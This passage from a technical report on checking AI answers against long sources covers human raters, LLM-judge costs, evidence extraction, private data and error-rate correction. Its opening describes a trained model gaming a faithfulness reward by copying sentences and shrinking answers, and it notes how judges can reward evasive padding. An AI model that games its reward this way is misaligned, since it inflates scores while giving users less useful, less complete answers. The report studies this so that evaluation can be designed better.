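Suppose the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the model's own. If the model increases the share of sentences it copies from 40% to 80%, the reward rises from 0.86 to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

In the paper's experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, this kind of training raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and a measure of whether they contained the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Common defenses against one shortcut pushed the model towards another. The paper proposes basing the credit on sentences the model wrote itself.

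A judge with the whole source can't prevent evasive responses if it checks only whether the source supports what they say, which is why the judges for FACTS Grounding also fail responses for being evasive.

The reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) labels each sentence separately for faithfulness to the source and for correctness. It can mark a sentence as faithful but incorrect when the source is out of date, or as unfaithful but correct when the model that wrote it has added sound general knowledge. However, it is instructed to label sentences without any real information as faithful, so using the faithfulness label alone would still reward padding.

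*LongRM* (2025) uses a judge that checks answers about a long document against a few key clues selected from it. The clues show what a good answer should draw on, so the judge can penalise an answer that omits them. But the judge is instructed to rely only on the clues, so a model trained on its scores may learn to avoid faithful and useful statements that only the rest of the document supports.

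## The cost of full context

A language model can read a 20,000-token source for ten cents or less, while a person needs about an hour. Some sources require an expert reader, and others can't leave the hospital or company that holds them.

### Long documents and human raters

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. 73% of the papers had no human evaluation of long summaries. Most of these had no human evaluation at all, and 17 had it only for short summaries.

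Of the 44 papers that had people judge long summaries, 12 reported how well the raters agreed and 2 released the raw ratings. In 20 papers, researchers complained that such evaluation was slow, difficult or expensive, mainly because the texts were long.

Krishna and colleagues then tested three ways of making the work cheaper or more reliable, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories (averaging about 5,200 words) and biomedical articles (averaging about 3,100).

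#### Clause by clause

Some raters gave each summary a single score for faithfulness. Others decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the standard deviation of three raters' scores on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One score for the whole | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
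| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. An average of many yes-or-no answers tends to vary less than a single overall impression, and two raters can reach the same average while rejecting different clauses. Agreement on individual clauses is better evidence that raters agree. Kappa was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the biomedical articles, so raters mostly rejected the same clauses. The average also gives partial credit, so a summary with one invented clause in ten scores 90, although it would fail under the strict rule in AIS.

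#### Half the clauses

When each rater judged only a random half of a summary's clauses, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from the full set (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30–40%.

Having each rater check a random half of a summary's clauses saves less than half the time, because the rater still needs to know the source. It also works worse for good summaries. If only one clause is wrong, a rater will miss it half the time, and three raters with separately drawn halves will all miss it one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found that it hardly mattered for the error-prone systems of 2022, but it matters more for current models.

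#### Highlighted passages

The researchers also altered 50 clauses to make them false, left 50 others unchanged, and had raters check them with or without highlights in the story. Some highlights came from a program called SuperPAL, and the researchers chose others by hand.

| | No highlights | SuperPAL's highlights | Highlights chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
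| Seconds per clause | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Seconds per clause, first five | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Highlights saved raters time only at the start, while they were still getting to know the story. Someone who checks one short answer against a long document is always at that stage, so highlights may help more in that case, though the study didn't test this.

In a questionnaire, almost all the raters said they had to read the entire source even with the highlights. They found highlights least helpful for unsupported clauses. A program can't highlight evidence that doesn't exist, so the rater has to search the whole document before rejecting the clause.

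Hiring cheaper raters can reduce accuracy. In a screening test with altered summaries, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. Krishna and colleagues paid their freelancers $15 to $20 an hour.

### Hiring people who have already read the book

A novel takes most people several hours to read. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying for that time by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. Almost all the books were from 2023 and 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

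Five language models summarised each of 26 books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and quoted evidence where possible. Readers could search the text of the book, but the researchers didn't expect them to reread it.

Each reader received $200 per book for about 11 hours' work, or roughly $18 an hour. The total was $5,200, or $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim. The average book had 121,000 tokens, or about 91,000 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would have taken more than six hours, so paying people to read the books first would have raised the total cost by more than half.

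The researchers found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.621. Most claims were faithful, so chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

Long sessions might make raters careless, but none of these studies measured fatigue directly. *FABLES* came closest, by comparing readers' labels for the first and last of the five summaries they read. In five books, 46 claims had the same meaning in both summaries, and readers gave all 46 the same label both times. This is reassuring about consistency but doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a reader who misremembers the plot will make the same mistake both times.

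Readers who know a book well may know things that aren't in it. One reader rejected the claim that "Wildfire" is the first book in its series because it is the second, although the book doesn't give its place in the series. The claim was unsupported, but the same reader might have accepted the claim that it is the second, which the book doesn't support either.

An earlier study of book summaries, *BooookScore* (2023), avoided having evaluators read the books by assessing only coherence. An evaluator can judge coherence from the summary alone, but a coherent summary can still get the plot wrong.

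Recent projects still need a lot of human time. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used 160 hours of annotation to check an automatic method for evaluating summaries of lawsuits. Experts had spent one to four hours writing each reference summary.

### People and tokens compared

Suppose a team wants to check 10,000 answers, each based on a different 20,000-token source. An LLM judge that reads every source once will process 200 million tokens. Kumar and colleagues give input prices of $0.30 per million tokens for their cheapest judge and $5 for their most expensive.

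Assuming that 20,000 tokens are about 15,000 words, a person who reads 240 words a minute would need 62.5 minutes to read one source. At $18 an hour, that would cost $18.75. The excerpts in the table are 11% of the source, the same share as in Kumar and colleagues' test, where using excerpts lowered recall slightly and added some false positives.

| Reader | Full source | 11% excerpt |
|---|---|---|
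| Judge at $0.30 per million tokens | $60 | $6.60 |
| Judge at $5 per million tokens | $1,000 | $110 |
| Person at $18 an hour | $187,500 | $20,625 |

Paying an expert $100 an hour to read the full sources would cost just over $1 million. These figures assume one reader per source and exclude time spent checking claims. Checking ten claims per answer at 41 seconds each would add about $20,500, as much as reading the excerpts.

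The cost figures for the judges leave out their output. If each verdict takes 500 tokens, output would add $12.50 for the cheaper judge and $125 for the more expensive one, at the prices Kumar and colleagues list. That is more than the cost of reading the excerpts, so shortening the source further would save little.

Newer models don't necessarily cost less. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash until the end of 2026 and $1.50 after that, so the same 200 million tokens would cost $150 at the first price and $300 at the second. Customers who can wait for results may pay less, since an older Anthropic price page lists batch processing at half price.

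Checking many claims against one source also costs much less per claim if the source text is stored. Kim and colleagues had models check 723 claims from seven books, sending the whole book with each claim, for a total of roughly 71 million tokens. According to Anthropic's price page, rereading stored text with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens, 5% of the normal price. The 71 million tokens would cost about $284 at the normal price and about $18 with storage. The stored copy lasts only five minutes or an hour, so the judge has to check all the claims about one book together.

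For an LLM judge, then, cost is rarely a good reason to leave out the source.

### Extracting evidence before judging

Cost was a better reason to shorten an evaluator's context in 2023, when GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso et al., 2023) proposed a method called Extract-then-Evaluate. A program picks the source sentences that best match the summary, for example those that share the most words with it, until it reaches a length limit. It then restores their original order, and GPT-4 scores the summary against this shortened source.

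The table shows how well GPT-4's scores correlated with human faithfulness scores, and the cost per summary.

| Summaries | Whole document | Best short extract |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 0.64 ($0.11) | 0.75 ($0.05) |
| Science-fiction stories | 0.51 ($0.14) | 0.85 ($0.04) |

Extracts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens generally worked best. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 overlooked information in the middle of long documents.

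The gains are probably smaller than they look. There were only 40 summaries of each type, and the researchers picked the best of many extraction settings after seeing the results. GPT-4's context window was also only about 8,000 tokens at the time, so they cut off the end of any document that didn't fit.

Extracts did worse in *FABLES*. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's F1 score for identifying unfaithful claims with each of three kinds of evidence.

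| Evidence | F1 for unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| Five retrieved passages | 0.249 |
| The human reader's quotations | 0.259 |
| The whole book | 0.386 |

The quotations often used pronouns where the claims used names, so only someone who knew the story could understand them. Other claims, such as whether the narrative is linear, depend on the entire book. Even with the whole book, the best judge, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.582. These models are obsolete, but a short extract still can't support a claim about a whole plot, whichever model is judging.

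An evaluator can also search the source instead of reading all of it. Dou and colleagues built an agent that looks through court files for 26 items, such as the filing date and any settlement. It can list the documents, search for phrases and read up to 10,000 tokens at a time, and it saves a quotation with each item it finds. The agent used 36–54% fewer tokens than methods that read everything.

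Because the agent searches for items on a fixed list, it can find facts that the summary left out, unlike an extract built from the summary's own claims. But 78% of the expert summaries included facts that weren't on the list, so this method tests completeness more than faithfulness.

### Material that raters may not see

Some evaluators can't be given the source, whatever the budget. A freelancer usually has no right to read a patient's records, and a company may have promised its customers not to share their files.

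These limits also make earlier work harder to check. When Krishna and colleagues asked other researchers for their raw human ratings, some cited lost access or compliance issues. Kim and colleagues published their readers' labels and quotations but couldn't publish the books because of copyright.

Removing private details can also remove evidence that a rater needs. In the earlier railway example, a passenger qualifies for a half-price ticket because they are 67. If the team blacks out the age, a rater can't check the assistant's reply. Replacing 67 with 70 throughout the conversation and the reply hides the real age without changing the verdict, since both ages are over 65. According to Kumar and colleagues' argument, an edit to the source is safe if it never makes two cases that need different verdicts look the same.

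Another option, suggested by the approach in *FABLES*, is to use people who already have access to the context. A hospital's own nurses can check summaries of its records without anyone else seeing the records, although their time is expensive and they may fill gaps from memory.

Anthropic charges 10% more to process an LLM judge's data only in the United States. US-only processing helps if the restriction concerns location. If the data can't go to an outside company at all, a team can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Dou and colleagues found that open models did about as well as GPT-5 at comparing summaries with expert references. Those comparisons didn't require reading the court files, so they are only weak evidence that open models can check a long source.

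### Choosing a view with a small sample

To measure what is lost when an evaluator sees less than the full source, a team can test a few hundred randomly chosen answers. If the evaluator is a model, the same model judges each answer twice, once with the reduced context and once with the full source. Human evaluation needs a separate group of raters for each condition, because raters who have read the full source can't judge as if they hadn't.

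If the verdicts differ, someone with the full source decides which is right. Answers with matching verdicts don't affect the comparison, even if both verdicts are wrong. Running the full-source judge a second time also helps, since some verdicts will change by chance.

Let m be the extra share of answers in which the cheap view misses an error, and a the extra share in which it raises a false alarm. The full source is worth paying for if its extra cost per answer is less than

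m × (cost of a missed error) + a × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that, in a sample of 200, using the excerpt causes 4 extra misses and 8 extra false alarms, so m is 0.02 and a is 0.04. If a miss costs $20 and a false alarm costs $1, these extra errors cost an average of $0.44 per answer. Giving the $5 judge the full source adds about $0.09 per answer, so it is worth the money.

Giving a person the full context adds $16.69, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $830. That threshold is very uncertain because it is based on only 4 misses in 200. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 5%, which puts the threshold between about $330 and $1,700.

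Settling the 12 disagreements would take one person about 12.5 hours of reading and cost $225. Reading the sources for all 200 answers would take 208 hours and cost $3,750, but it would also let the team estimate how many of the 10,000 answers contain errors.

### Correcting an estimated error rate

The share of answers that a judge flags is usually not the share that contain errors. Let p be the share flagged, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. If e is the true share of faulty answers, then p = e × r + (1 − e) × f, and so

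e = (p − f) / (r − f).

In this report's first numerical example, an evaluator flagged 31 of 100 answers, with a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. The formula gives 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%, which was the true rate. If the share flagged later fell to 26%, the estimate would fall to about 11%, so a small change in flags can mean that errors have nearly halved.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with r and f estimated from a human-labelled sample. The correction's accuracy depends heavily on the gap between r and f. On LLM-AggreFact, that gap was about 0.57 for Kumar and colleagues' informed judge but only 0.15 for the blind one.

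Suppose each judge checks 10,000 answers, 20% of them faulty, and people label a random 200 using the full source. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for four ways to estimate the error rate.

| Method | Informed judge | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the flag rate using r and f | ±9 points | ±46 points |
| Add the average difference between labels and flags | ±6 points | ±8 points |
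| Ignore the judge and count errors in the sample | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Blend the labels and flags (PPI++) | ±5 points | ±5.5 points |

Even after correction, the blind judge's estimate has too wide a margin of error to be useful. The team would get a far better estimate by counting the errors in its 200 labelled answers, and even the informed judge adds little to that.

Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' responses. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. Their theory implies that to reach that point, a judge equally accurate on sound and faulty answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are faulty.

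They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. That example isn't a useful guide to sample size, because its numbers imply that no answers were correct, and the interval can't extend below zero. Their intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide.

The last three rows of the table are versions of one formula, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also uses:

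error share in the sample + λ × (flag rate for all answers − flag rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 adds the average difference. PPI++ is the safest choice for a random sample because it chooses the λ with the smallest expected margin of error, which gives a poor judge little weight.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on r and f still works when the share of faulty answers differs between the labelled sample and the full set, as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Under that condition, a team could reuse last month's labels after its system improved.

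But those rates can change when the system changes. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The gap between r and f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison in Fiedler's case study, reusing one model's calibration for both gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same could happen with faithfulness if one model quotes its source and another paraphrases it, so a team comparing models should label a sample from each.

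All these methods treat the human labels as correct, although people miss errors even with the full source. They also estimate only the overall rate of faulty answers. To find which of the other 9,800 answers are faulty, the team still needs an evaluator that can check each one against its source.
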